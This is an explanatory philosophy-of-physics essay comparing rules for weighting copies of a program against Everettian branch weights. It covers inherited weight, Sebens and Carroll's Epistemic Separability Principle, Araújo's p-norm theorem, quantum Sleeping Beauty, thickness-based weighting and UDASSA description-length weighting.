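The rule also does not specify which copies should inherit weight. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), Schwarz argues that Dr. Evil should stay confident that he is the original when someone builds a duplicate of him elsewhere. On this view, a program that kept running while a technician copied it might keep all of its weight. The two-step case avoids this complication because none of its copies is the original.

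### A lottery with a trillion winners

Inherited weight also prevents an agent from using copies to manipulate what it should expect to experience. *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky 2009) describes a program that buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, where every ticket wins on some branch. This ticket's winning branch has a weight of one in a billion. The program arranges to be suspended before the draw. If it loses, it wakes up without being copied. If it wins, the computer runs a trillion copies of it for ten seconds, long enough for them to see that they have won, and then merges them back into one program.

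If each copy counts for as much as a single program on the same branch would, the winners have a combined weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, compared with about 1 for the loser. The program should then be about 99.9 per cent confident (1,000/1,001) that it will wake up to a win. If the copies instead inherit equal shares of the program's weight on their branch, each winning copy has a weight of 10⁻⁹/10¹² = 10⁻²¹, and the trillion copies together have 10⁻⁹. When they merge, the resulting program has that same total weight.

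| Time after waking | Programs on the winning branch | Probability of a win, counting copies | Probability of a win, inherited weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 trillion | about 99.9% | 1 in a billion |
| 15 seconds | 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Yudkowsky put the problem to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Yudkowsky objects that this breaks the ordinary rules of probability. A program that has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, so the probability of a win should not drop in between. If the probability instead stayed high throughout, a program could make itself likely to experience a winning branch just by briefly using more processors.

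A weaker rule also blocks the trick, so the lottery does not show that copies within a single branch must follow the inheritance rule. Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, suggests in passing that if a branch contained several copies of an observer, they should split the branch's weight equally. The winners would still share one billionth. But this rule gives A, B1 and B2 a third each if they are on the same branch.

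The two rules give different probabilities in a variant without a lottery. A technician makes two copies of a program, shows one a red screen and the other a green screen, then runs the red copy as a trillion copies for ten seconds before merging them. If all copies on the branch have equal weight, the program should be almost certain that it will see red during those ten seconds. If copies inherit their weight, the probability stays at one half. The inherited-weight rule is therefore needed to prevent this kind of manipulation within a branch.

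### A simulation with a fixed number of worlds

Araújo describes a simulation in which inherited weight has a clear physical meaning. In Kent's button universe, the simulators create new worlds at every branching. In Araújo's reversed version, they start with many identical worlds and never add more. When an inhabitant makes a measurement, the simulators write one result into some of the worlds and a different result into the others.

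Four worlds are enough for the two-step case. The table compares them with the copied program.

| Stage | Copied program | Reversed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 run | 4 worlds |
| After the first split | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |
| After the second split | A: 1, B1: 1, B2: 1 | A: 2, B1: 1, B2: 1 |
| A's final share by counting | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the reversed simulation, the second split divides B's two worlds between B1 and B2 but leaves A's worlds and the total number unchanged. Counting worlds therefore gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for A, B1 and B2, the same as inherited weight. The two methods also agree when the splits are uneven. Suppose that at each measurement twice as many worlds get the second result as the first. Of nine worlds, three become A and six become B, and B's six then divide into two for B1 and four for B2. Counting gives 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9, the same as multiplying the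 shares at each step (1/3, 2/3 × 1/3 and 2/3 × 2/3).

Substitution also works in the four-world case. Suppose A receives 8, B1 receives 4 and B2 receives nothing. The average over the four worlds is (8 + 8 + 4 + 0)/4 = 5. Replacing B's measurement with its average value, 2, gives the same answer, (8 + 2)/2 = 5. For the three computers, counting gives (8 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4, while substitution still gives 5. The two methods disagree because the second copying added a computer to the count.

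A technician could build something like the reversed simulation by running a program on four machines in step and then giving them different inputs. A would then run on two machines, which would give it twice the weight of B1 if identical runs count separately. But in the original two-step case, A runs on only one machine. The technique would also soon become impractical, since twenty successive two-way splits would require more than a million machines at the start. Araújo also warns that neither simulation is a realistic model of many-worlds, because both need an exponentially large number of worlds.

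### The missing counterpart of amplitude

In quantum mechanics, the amplitude of B1's branch is the product of the amplitudes at the two splits, so it carries a record of how the branch arose, and no one has to set aside a stock of worlds in advance. Someone who knew the complete final quantum state could work out that A's branch has twice the weight of B1's.

An engineer who examined the three computers would find no such quantity. The technician might have logged that B1 and B2 came from a second copying, but deleting the log would not change how the programs run. If the technician had instead put the same three programs on the same machines in a single step, each would have inherited 1/3. In an online post, Miller and Turchin describe this dependence on copying history as a "hidden variable" in the probability of being a particular copy, and consider it a serious drawback.

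Merging makes the problem worse. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) describes an agent, Freya, whose two copies wake up in different rooms, lose their memories of the rooms and then merge. It seems natural to add the copies' weights, because the merged Freya is causally and psychologically continuous with both. Now suppose that the lottery's trillion winners are exactly alike. Merging them would leave one program with a weight of 10⁻⁹. Deleting all but one would leave the same program in the same state, but with a weight of only 10⁻²¹ if the deleted copies' weight is lost.

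Yudkowsky points out that quantum branching and merging both preserve total weight, but sees no clear way to make similar rules for programs. The number of processors can rise or fall, and someone can move processors from one set of minds to another.

A defender could reply that a copy's causal history is a physical fact even if it leaves no trace in the machine, and that agents may care about it. Kent compares the problem to providing for one's genetic descendants. In his example, an agent has three successors after one experiment, and one of them then splits in two. If the agent leaves a third of its resources to each successor, the two produced by the split inherit a sixth each. Concern for the recipients, unlike the resources, does not have to be divided this way. A grandparent who leaves equal sums to two children knows that the grandchildren in the larger family may each get less, but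 need not think that any of them matters less.

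## The view that copies are counted and branches are weighted

If the copies all matter equally, each of the three computers should get 1/3. Anyone who accepts both this and the Born rule for branches has to explain why the two cases differ. Sebens and Carroll argue that both answers follow from one principle about what an agent may ignore. Their argument concerns self-locating uncertainty, so the weights are probabilities of being one successor or another. Araújo also defends counting copies and weighting branches, but for decisions, with an argument closer to Deutsch's.

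### Elga's rule for identical agents

Elga's verdict on Dr. Evil extends to any number of agents. If N agents have exactly the same experiences and a hypothesis is true of n of them, each agent who knows this should give the hypothesis probability n/N. As long as the programs on the three computers have the same experiences, each should therefore think itself equally likely to be A, B1 or B2.

Applying Elga's rule to branches means counting them, which conflicts with the Born rule in the quantum form of the two-step case. Sebens and Carroll point out that if Elga's rule had no exceptions, the experiments that support quantum mechanics would refute the Everett interpretation.

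Sebens and Carroll do not rely on Wallace's complaint that branch counting is diachronically inconsistent, because Dr. Evil's confidence also shifts predictably when the duplicate appears, and they find that reasonable. They object instead that under branch counting, Alice's probability for down falls when her colleague Bob makes the second measurement, although his measurement affects neither her nor her device.

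### The Epistemic Separability Principle

Sebens and Carroll propose that the probability of being one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of the rest of the universe. They call this the Epistemic Separability Principle (ESP). To apply it, an agent picks out a set of subsystems that together contain every observer with the agent's experiences. The probability of being in a particular subsystem must then be the same in every possible universe that contains those subsystems in the same states and has no such observers elsewhere.

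Dr. Evil can therefore ignore what is happening in the Earth's core or on Neptune, unless someone on Neptune has built another duplicate of him. Elga's argument for equal probabilities assumes that the result of an extra coin toss has no bearing on whether one is the original or the duplicate. Sebens and Carroll think something like ESP must justify this assumption, so in their view anyone Elga persuades has already accepted part of ESP.

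To apply the principle to quantum mechanics, we need a way to describe one part of a larger system. After two systems interact, neither usually has a quantum state of its own, because the full state describes them only jointly. Physicists instead describe each one by a reduced density matrix, a table of numbers that they calculate from the full state by summing over everything outside the system of interest. Suppose that the device has measured the electron with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and Alice has not looked. The reduced density matrix of Alice and the device is then:

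| | Device reads up | Device reads down |
|---|---|---|
| **Device reads up** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Device reads down** | 0 | 1/3 |

The diagonal entries are the total branch weights of the two readings. The other two entries represent interference between the readings, and decoherence has reduced them nearly to zero.

Under ESP-QM, the quantum version of the principle, the probability of a recorded result depends only on the reduced density matrix of the agent and the device that recorded it. In the two-step case, the diagonal entries are both 1/2 after the first measurement. Bob's measurement splits the up branch but doesn't change these entries, so Alice's probability for down must stay the same. The number of branches that contribute to each entry doesn't matter either, so the principle still applies when there is no definite number of branches.

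### Swapping the displays

ESP-QM requires the probabilities to stay fixed, and Sebens and Carroll show that it also determines what they are. Suppose that up and down have equal amplitudes. One display shows the result, and another shows a heart if the result is up and a diamond if it is down. Before Alice looks at either display, the state is

√(1/2) |up; heart⟩ + √(1/2) |down; diamond⟩.

If someone had wired the second display the other way round, the state would instead be

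√(1/2) |up; diamond⟩ + √(1/2) |down; heart⟩.

Call these states 1 and 2. The argument compares them as follows:

1. The reduced density matrix of Alice and the spin display is the same in both states, so down has the same probability in both.
2. The reduced density matrix of Alice and the second display is also the same in both, so heart has the same probability in both.
3. In state 1, the heart branch is the up branch. In state 2, it is the down branch.
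4. Therefore P₁(up) = P₁(heart) = P₂(heart) = P₂(down) = P₁(down), and each result has probability 1/2.

With unequal amplitudes, rewiring the display would change the weight of the heart and step 2 would fail. For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Sebens and Carroll use three displays and three branches of equal weight. They compare two ways of wiring them:

| Branch (weight 1/3 each) | First wiring | Second wiring |
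|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, diamond, club | up, heart, club |
| 2 | up, heart, spade | up, heart, club |
| 3 | down, heart, club | down, diamond, spade |

Under the second wiring, down, diamond and spade all appear on the same branch, so they must have the same probability. Each display taken separately has the same reduced density matrix under both wirings, so by ESP-QM the three symbols are also equally probable under the first wiring. There they appear on three different branches, so each branch has probability 1/3, and up, which appears on two of them, has probability 2/3. A single device with only two readings has the same reduced density matrix, so the probabilities are the same without the extra displays.

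The mathematics is close to Wallace's, but the premises are different. In Wallace's proof, Alice erases the result and must not mind the branching this may cause. This proof doesn't depend on what Alice wants, because it is only about what she should believe.

### Swapping the laboratories

For classical copies, Sebens and Carroll strengthen the principle to Strong ESP, which makes the position of each subsystem irrelevant too. Moving a subsystem, rotating it or shifting it in time should not affect the probability of being in it. It should not matter to Dr. Evil, for instance, whether the philosophers build the replica in America or on Mars. Sebens and Carroll think it also shouldn't matter if the philosophers scan the moon base now and build the replica next week.

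Now imagine moving the moon base to where the replica stands and the replica to where the moon base stands. If the two are physically identical, this produces exactly the universe we started with. By Strong ESP, the probability of being in the moon base equals the probability of being in the same base after the move. But the moved base is simply the replica, so

P(moon base) = P(moved moon base) = P(replica),

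and each probability is 1/2. With more copies, we can swap them two at a time. The three computers therefore get 1/3 each.

For Sebens and Carroll, the same swap does not make all branches equally probable. They treat the number in front of each term of the reduced density matrix as part of that branch's state, because without it nobody could reconstruct the state of the whole system. Two branches with weights 2/3 and 1/3 therefore differ physically, even if Alice's brain is in the same condition on both. When the weights are equal, the swap gives the same probabilities as the Born rule.

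Much of the view depends on including the number, because without it the swap would support branch counting. A branch counter might say that the weight of Alice's branch doesn't affect her experience, so it gives her no more evidence about where she is than the position of Dr. Evil's base gives him. *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse* treats equal probability for each branch as the natural starting point. Sebens and Carroll can reply that their principle concerns the complete physical states of the subsystems, which include more than the observers can feel.

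The philosopher Alastair Wilson reaches the same division in another way. He regards each Everettian branch as a different possible world. Elga's rule covers only agents within one possible world, so it applies to copies on the same branch and leaves the weighting of branches open. Sebens and Carroll think their account explains more, because it derives the equal probabilities and the Born rule from one source.

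### Copies on different branches

An agent may be unsure both which branch it is on and which copy it is on that branch. For observers in identical physical states, Sebens and Carroll give the rule

P(i) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where wᵢ is the weight of the branch that observer i is on, and the sum runs over all the observers. Each copy counts for the full weight of its branch, so the weights need not add up to one before the division. If all the copies share a branch, the rule gives them equal probabilities. If there is one on each branch, it reduces to the Born rule.

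Suppose one copy of a program is on a branch of weight 0.9 and a hundred copies are on a branch of weight 0.1. The total weight is 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the probability of being the lone copy is 0.9/10.9, or about 8 per cent. With inherited weight, that probability would be 90 per cent, and if every copy on both branches counted equally, it would be about 1 per cent.

We can also apply the rule to versions of the two-step case in which one split is quantum and the other is classical:

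| First split | Second split | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum | Quantum | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Quantum | Classical | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Classical | Quantum | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Classical | Classical | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only the second split affects the result. If it is classical, B1 and B2 each have the full weight of B's branch. If A and B are computers in one room and the second split is quantum, the measurement divides the whole room into two branches of equal weight, each with a version of A. The two versions of A together count for as much as B1 and B2 combined.

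Under this rule, unlike under inherited weight, an agent can use copies to change what it should expect to experience. In the quantum lottery, a program that has just woken up should be almost certain that it has won, until the copies merge. Defenders of the rule have to accept this or find a reason to treat copies that exist only briefly differently.

### Quantum Sleeping Beauty

Sebens and Carroll test the rule on quantum versions of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In the original puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands one way, and twice if it lands the other, erasing her memory in between. When she wakes, she has to say how likely each result is. Some philosophers say the result with one awakening still has probability 1/2, and others say 1/3.

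In the first quantum version, a measurement with equal amplitudes for up and down replaces the coin. If the result is down, Beauty wakes on Monday with her memory intact. If it is up, she wakes on Monday, forgets that waking, and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes remembering nothing after Sunday, she could be in any of three situations, two on the up branch and one on the down branch. Each branch has weight 1/2, but the rule gives each situation probability 1/3, so up has probability 2/3.

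In the second version, an up result leads to another measurement, again with equal amplitudes, which determines whether she wakes on Monday or on Tuesday. She wakes only once on each branch. The three situations now have weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and up has probability 1/2.

The first answer seems to contradict the Born rule, which assigns the up outcome a probability of 1/2 in both versions. Sebens and Carroll reply that the Born rule correctly quantifies the uncertainty from the measurement. In the first version, Beauty is also uncertain because the up branch contains two awakenings that she can't tell apart. Although these happen to one person at different times, they play the same role as two classical copies.

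### Many observers on one branch

Page (2009), in *The Born Rule Dies*, describes a similar problem in cosmology. In a large enough universe, a single branch may contain many laboratories that are exactly alike. Page argues that the Born rule then fails to give an observer inside one of them the probabilities they need.

In its general form, the Born rule links each possible result to a yes-or-no question about the physical system, represented by a projection operator. The quantum state gives the probability of a yes. The questions for different results must exclude one another, or their probabilities may add up to more than one. But with two identical laboratories, one observer can see result 1 while the other sees result 2, so the answer to both questions can be yes.

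Page proves the point with a universe of two regions, each containing an observer who sees 1 or 2. Write |12⟩ for the state in which the first observer sees 1 and the second sees 2. An observer who doesn't know which region they are in should be certain of seeing 1 if the state is |11⟩ and 2 if it is |22⟩. If the state is |12⟩, |21⟩ or any superposition of the two, each result occurs once, so both should have probability 1/2. No fixed yes-or-no question gives the right probability in every case. Any question that gives the right probabilities for |11⟩ and |22⟩ gives 0 or 1 for at least one superposition of |12⟩ and |21⟩, where the probability should be 1/2.

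Classical physics has the same gap, as Page notes. A complete description of a classical universe might show that both observations occur, but it would not contain the probability of making either one. We would have to add a rule, such as dividing the number of times each observation occurs by the total number of observations.

Sebens and Carroll's rule gives the probability of being each observer, and the Born rule then gives the probabilities for that observer's measurement. Suppose two identical observers on the same branch are about to measure different electrons. One electron has a weight of 0.9 for up and the other has 0.2. An observer who is equally likely to be either should assign a probability of 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.55 to measuring up.

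However, this is only one possible solution. Page lists several rules that use the same quantum state but give different probabilities, and favours one that averages over volume. Sebens and Carroll's rule can also fail to give defined probabilities when the number of observers grows without limit. If a branch's weight shrinks more slowly than its population of observers grows, the sum in the rule becomes infinite.

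### Counting in Kent's universe

Araújo reaches the same division between branches and copies by asking what a bet is worth to an agent with several successors. The classical case is a version of Kent's button universe. A list next to the button shows the possible outcomes, each with a whole number and a reward. When an inhabitant presses the button, the simulators create the listed number of successor worlds for each outcome and pay that outcome's reward in each one.

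Araújo starts with four assumptions about the value of such a game:

- If every successor receives the same reward, the game is worth that reward.
- Increasing the rewards never makes a game worth less.
- Two sets of rewards paid out together are worth the sum of their separate values.
- Tiny changes to a game never cause a jump in its value.

These assumptions imply that an agent must value a game at a weighted average of its rewards, but they do not determine the weights. To determine them, Araújo adds a symmetry assumption. Each outcome has a coefficient, which is the number of worlds with that outcome in Kent's universe and the outcome's amplitude in quantum mechanics. The assumption is that the value of a game stays the same if two outcomes exchange both their coefficients and their rewards. Outcomes with equal coefficients therefore get equal weights.

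The last step divides outcomes with larger coefficients until all the coefficients are equal. Suppose that one outcome has coefficient 1 and reward r₁, and another has coefficient 2 and reward r₂. In Kent's universe, the second outcome consists of two worlds, so we can relabel them as separate outcomes with coefficient 1 each. There are then three equal outcomes, and the game is worth

(r₁ + 2r₂)/3.

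In quantum mechanics, dividing an amplitude preserves the sum of the squares. An amplitude of 2 can become two amplitudes of √2, and each of those can become two amplitudes of 1. This makes five equal outcomes in all, and the game is worth

(r₁ + 4r₂)/5.

Mathematicians call the sum of the coefficients' sizes the 1-norm, and the square root of the sum of their squares the 2-norm. Kent's universe preserves the 1-norm when it divides an outcome in this way, and quantum mechanics preserves the 2-norm. Araújo's theorem covers both, because in a theory that preserves the p-norm the weight of outcome i is

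|cᵢ|ᵖ / Σⱼ |cⱼ|ᵖ,

where cᵢ is its coefficient. Setting p = 1 gives counting and p = 2 gives the Born rule. Other values are mathematically possible, but Araújo describes theories with p other than 1 or 2 as rather pathological.

The theorem explains how one style of argument can support different rules. It applies to the copied program if the number of runs plays the part of the number of worlds. It is less effective against inherited weight, because it covers only a single round of branching, and after a single even split the two views agree. To get 1/3 for A in the two-step case, Araújo adds that a sequence of button presses is worth as much as a single press that creates the same worlds with the same rewards. A defender of inherited weight would reject that step and keep substitution instead. (In the reversed simulation, the same step agrees with inherited weight.)

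Araújo also objects to basing probability on self-locating uncertainty, because an agent needs probabilities before the measurement, when it has nothing to be uncertain about. The objection applies equally to a program deciding how to provide for copies that do not exist yet.

### Whether the principle is only a stipulation

Sebens and Carroll call ESP-QM well motivated but "not established beyond any doubt", and describe their derivation of the Born rule as provisional. They identify as a weak point that ESP-QM does not allow Alice's probability for down to fall when Bob's measurement creates a new copy of her, although ESP does not apply when a change creates new copies of the agent elsewhere. That exception is why A's probability may fall to 1/3 when a technician copies B.

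Sebens and Carroll explain that the exception is unavoidable in the classical case, because without it the existing copies would keep all of the probability and the new ones would have none. In the quantum case, the two new versions of Alice can share the probability that the up branch already had, so ESP-QM can do without the exception. Sebens and Carroll concede, however, that the extra branching might still be relevant.

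*Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) says more bluntly that a critic could accuse Sebens and Carroll of choosing a principle to get the answer they wanted for branches, then strengthening it to keep equal probabilities within a branch. The paper calls for a more fundamental reason to accept ESP. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) offers the reason that Alice has a single mind spanning both branches until she looks. If so, there would not be two Alices for a branch counter to count. But if the same idea applied to three identical computers, they would seem to share one mind, which would undermine copy counting as well.

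Other critics think the argument is circular. Dawid and Friederich (2019), in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, deny that ESP-QM is a special case of the general ESP. They argue that the only reason to believe ESP-QM is the empirical success of quantum mechanics, which includes the success of the Born rule. *Postulates and measurements in Everett's Quantum Mechanics* (2016) also describes the justification as circular, but suggests that Everettians could accept the principle as an unproven assumption.

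Part of this worry concerns the reduced density matrix, which textbooks often justify by saying that it gives the right measurement statistics. Sebens and Carroll justify it without mentioning probability. The reduced density matrices of the parts, together with the facts about how the parts are connected, determine the state of the whole. Each matrix also determines how its part will change while nothing else interacts with it. Sebens and Carroll admit they have not shown that the reduced density matrix is the only acceptable description of a part. Steeger and Read answer earlier charges of circularity against Everettian derivations in general by starting from the conditions under which branches are isolated from one another.

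Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, objects to the whole strategy, arguing that a rule of rationality cannot explain a physical law because nature does not depend on what anyone considers rational. This objection has some force if the aim is to explain why experiments follow the Born rule. It has much less force for the copied program, which only has to decide what to believe about which copy it is.

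### When Alice becomes two people

The most basic challenge comes from Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, who asks why there should be two Alices before she looks. The state after the measurement can be written in either of two ways:

|Alice⟩ (√(1/2) |up⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩)

= √(1/2) |Alice⟩ |up⟩ + √(1/2) |Alice⟩ |down⟩.

The first form seems to show one Alice who has not yet interacted with the device, and the second seems to show two, but they are mathematically the same state. Kent thinks the first reading is simpler and more natural, and on that reading Alice has nothing to be uncertain about.

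Sebens and Carroll choose the second because they think the whole world branches whenever any part of it does. They consider it arbitrary to decide separately for each object whether it has branched, since the answer would depend on how we divide the universe into objects. On their view, events in the Andromeda Galaxy are almost certainly splitting people on Earth all the time.

Immediate splitting fits badly with relativity, in which observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Kent asks whose standard of "immediately" applies if a measurement in Andromeda splits Alice immediately. Sebens and Carroll suggest that the number of Alices may depend on the choice of standard. Her probabilities would not depend on it, because distant events do not change the reduced density matrix on Earth.

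Kent doubts that ESP-QM can avoid these problems by leaving the number of branches vague. ESP-QM assigns a probability to the device having recorded up. The device certainly recorded up on some branch, so this must be the probability that it did so on Alice's own branch. We then need to know what her branch is and when she came to be on it.

Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, argues that immediate branching also destroys information the proof needs. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one of a pair of entangled particles, and Alice measures hers. If the whole world branches immediately, each branch now has its own distant Bob, whose local state is the one for that branch alone. Gao argues that this state no longer contains the amplitudes, so Bob can't derive the Born rule from it. Sebens and Carroll insist on keeping each branch's amplitude, which seems to answer the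 objection, but only if the amplitude is part of Bob's local situation.

None of this affects the claim that copies should count equally. Once the technician starts the second computer, there are two, whatever either program knows, and a person in the room can point to both. If ESP-QM failed, Elga's rule could still hold for the computers, and Everettians could derive the Born rule from Wallace's axioms or postulate it, but they would no longer have a single explanation for both rules.

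The classical argument, however, supports only part of Elga's rule. Swapping the laboratories shows that two copies are equally probable if they are physically identical, but Elga's rule requires only that they have the same experiences. If A runs on a much bulkier machine than B1, swapping them produces a different universe, and Strong ESP does not require their probabilities to be equal.

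## The view that weight follows the physical extent of the computation

If it matters that A's machine is bulkier than B1's, then classical copies have a physical quantity that could play the role of branch weight. An engineer could measure this quantity without knowing how the copies arose. In one version of this view, weight depends on how much matter carries out the computation. In the other, it depends on how easy the computation is to locate in the universe.

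### Cutting a computer in half

The case for the view begins with a computer two atoms thick. Each layer contains a complete set of circuits, and both layers carry the same signals. Slicing the computer between the layers leaves two computers, each a single atom thick, that run the same program as before.

Suppose that each thin computer counts as one run. Then either the thick computer already counted as two runs, or cutting it doubled the amount of experience without changing any step of the computation. The first option implies that the amount of experience depends on the hardware as well as the program. The second requires a moment at which the doubling happened, and it is hard to see why contact between the layers should matter if each could already run alone.

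Weighting by thickness adopts the first answer and can reproduce the numbers from the quantum cases. A computer three atoms thick can split into one of two atoms and one of one atom, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, like the branches of Alice's electron. The two-step case works like Araújo's reversed simulation, with four layers in place of four worlds. A gets two layers, and B1 and B2 split B's two, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But in the original case the technician restarted the program on separate machines, so each copy gets 1/3 if the machines are equally thick.

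Yudkowsky (2008) explores this kind of splitting in *Where Physics Meets Experience*, a story about aliens called Ebborians, whose brains are like sheets of paper. They reproduce when the sheet splits through its thickness, and they stay conscious throughout. One of them asks exactly when one mind becomes two. For many picoseconds the electrical charges in the two halves still affect each other, so the halves are neither a single computation nor fully separate. Another Ebborian replies that the question is meaningless, because no experiment or experience could reveal the moment.

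A third, Yu'el, describes a case in which the moment when one mind becomes two seems to matter. Someone anaesthetises an Ebborian, tosses a coin, and splits the Ebborian only if the coin lands heads. An Ebborian who counts minds should expect to see heads with probability 2/3, but only if the split has gone far enough to make two minds. Weighting by thickness gives 1/2 whether or not it has, because the two new sheets together are as thick as the old one, so there is no need to find an exact moment.

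Weighting by thickness also helps with merging. Yu'el imagines splitting into 500,000 thin brains that wake in green rooms and three much thicker ones that wake in red rooms. If every brain counts equally, the probability of green is more than 99.999 per cent. If the green brains then fuse into one, and the red brains into another, nearly all the probability has gone to one of just two survivors. But if the green brains together contain half of the original sheet, weighting by thickness gives green a probability of 1/2 both before and after the merger. Weighting by thickness doesn't block the quantum lottery trick, because the trillion winners there run on extra processors, so more matter is carrying out the winner's computation.

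The Ebborians' whole world also splits, through a fourth dimension, and they discover that the probability of being on one side is proportional to the square of its thickness. Yudkowsky means this as a parallel to the Born rule, but squaring would be a bad rule for hardware. In the four-layer example, the squared thicknesses of A and B are 4 and 4, which gives them 1/2 each. After B splits, the squares are 4, 1 and 1, so A's share rises to 2/3 although nothing has happened to A. Amplitudes don't have this problem because when a branch splits, the squared amplitudes of the parts sum to the square of the original. When a sheet splits, the thicknesses of the parts sum to the original thickness, so thickness corresponds to squared amplitude rather than to amplitude.

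### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom, who holds that identical brains have separate experiences, takes the other side of the dilemma and looks for the point at which the doubling happens. He imagines a computer made of copper wires, draws an imaginary plane along the length of each wire, inserts a thin sheet of insulation there, and then moves the two halves far apart. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and the halves are already independent before they move apart, so the doubling must happen when the insulation goes in. Until then, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond separately to its own inputs.

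On Bostrom's account, a wire counts only once however thick it is, because extra matter adds experience only if it can work independently. This is a weaker claim than weighting by thickness, but it still makes the amount of experience depend on the hardware, and the amount need not be a whole number.

One intermediate case is partial parallelism. Suppose an engineer doubles every logic gate, but the outputs of each pair rejoin immediately. This adds no experience, because a single gate is too simple to have any. If the engineer makes the doubled stretches longer, one of them will eventually be large enough to support some experience by itself. That part of the experience then exists twice, and the rest exists once.

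Unreliable components lead to a stranger result. In one of Bostrom's examples, each gate gives the right output with probability 0.99, and on one run they all happen to do so. Perfectly reliable gates would produce a full experience, while gates with completely random outputs would produce none, even if those outputs happened to match the program's at every step. As reliability falls between these two cases, the experience must either switch off suddenly or diminish gradually. Bostrom thinks a sudden switch would be arbitrary and concludes that a system could have, say, 0.85 of an experience, which would feel no fainter than a whole one.

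Suppose A runs on a reliable computer, and B1 and B2 run on computers that each produce 0.85 of an experience. Weighting by quantity gives A a share of 1/2.7, or about 37 per cent, and B1 and B2 about 31.5 per cent each. The 0.85 is only an illustration, because Bostrom does not offer a formula for turning reliability into a fraction. A sceptic could say that the number of experiences is indeterminate in such cases. Bostrom answers that fractions would then be a way of making a vague concept more precise.

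This quantity differs from branch weight because it depends on errors the components could have made but didn't. If the errors are quantum events, branch weight already accounts for them. After 1,000 independent operations at 99 per cent reliability, the branches without any errors have a total weight of about 1 in 23,000. Reducing the weight of an error-free run again because its components were unreliable seems to count the same randomness twice.

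### Weighting by description length

In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a rule that covers both the split computer and separate machines. Under this rule, an experience has a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest description that picks out the computation behind it.

Hal Finney explains where this formula comes from in *Summary of UDASSA*. UDASSA stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The formula assumes a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, that is fed random bits. The chance that the bits spell out a particular program k bits long is 2⁻ᵏ, so short programs come up far more often than long ones. The weight of an experience is the chance that the machine outputs it.

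Finney suspects that most of the weight of experiences like ours comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe from its laws, and the second finds an observer inside it. Copies in the same universe can share the first part, so their relative weights depend on how many bits it takes to locate each one. A copy that takes two more bits to locate than another has a quarter of its weight.

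Now take the computer that is two atoms thick, and suppose that locating it takes k bits. After the cut, a description has to find the same place and then add one more bit to specify the upper or the lower half. The total weight is

2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵏ,

the same as before. If the technician instead leaves the first computer alone and builds another that is just as easy to locate, each takes k bits and the total doubles. The table uses k = 10 to keep the numbers small.

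| Arrangement | Bits to locate each run | Weight of each run | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thick computer | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| The same computer cut in half | 11 | 1/2,048 | 1/1,024 |
| Two separate computers | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/512 |

Christiano's rule gives up substrate independence, the idea that only the program matters, not what it runs on. Christiano regards this as an advantage because he found that treating all simulations alike led to wild inconsistencies. The rule also makes two copies with probability 1/2 worth the same as one copy for certain. Sebens and Carroll's rule likewise counts two copies on a branch of weight 1/2 as much as one copy on a branch of weight 1. Under inherited weight, the two copies would together count for only half as much as the one copy.

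### How closely this matches branch weight

Christiano's weight matches branch weight well when a computer is split. The total stays fixed however often someone divides the machine, and an extra bit at each even split halves the weight of each copy, as an even quantum measurement halves the weight of each branch. The match fails when someone adds hardware, because a technician with a spare computer can create new weight of Christiano's kind, while Alice can't create new branch weight by making a second measurement.

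To apply the rule to branches, a description must also specify which branch an observer is on. This could take log₂(1/w) extra bits for a branch of weight w, which is one bit for a weight of 1/2 and two for 1/4. The formula 2⁻ᵏ would then reproduce the Born rule. But this works only if the description language has shorter codes for branches with more weight. A language that numbered the branches with codes of equal length would lead to branch counting. Christiano hoped to show that the number of ways to specify an experience is proportional to squared amplitude, and was prepared to reject the theory, at least tentatively, if it could not account for the Born rule.

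The two kinds of weight also apply to different things. Finney assigns weights to "observer moments", periods of consciousness too short to contain any noticeable change. When Alice's branch splits, the new weights add up to the old one, so dividing a new weight by the old one gives a probability. When a technician adds a second computer, the two later moments together have twice the weight of the earlier one, so the same division gives each of them a probability of 1. Dividing by the new total fixes this, but that is an extra rule. The weights themselves don't determine which later moments succeed the earlier one.

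Wei Dai proposed the theory before Christiano, on an online mailing list. The wiki page *UDASSA* quotes a comment in which Dai says he gave up the theory for a different approach to decision theory.

### The choice of description language

The length of a description depends on the language. Adding a translation program of fixed length converts any description from one language to another, so the lengths differ by at most a constant number of bits. Finney sees this as a point in the theory's favour, because all such languages agree on the weights up to a constant factor. However, even a ten-bit translation program allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That may not matter when descriptions differ by thousands of bits, but descriptions of the locations of three computers in one room might differ by only two or three.

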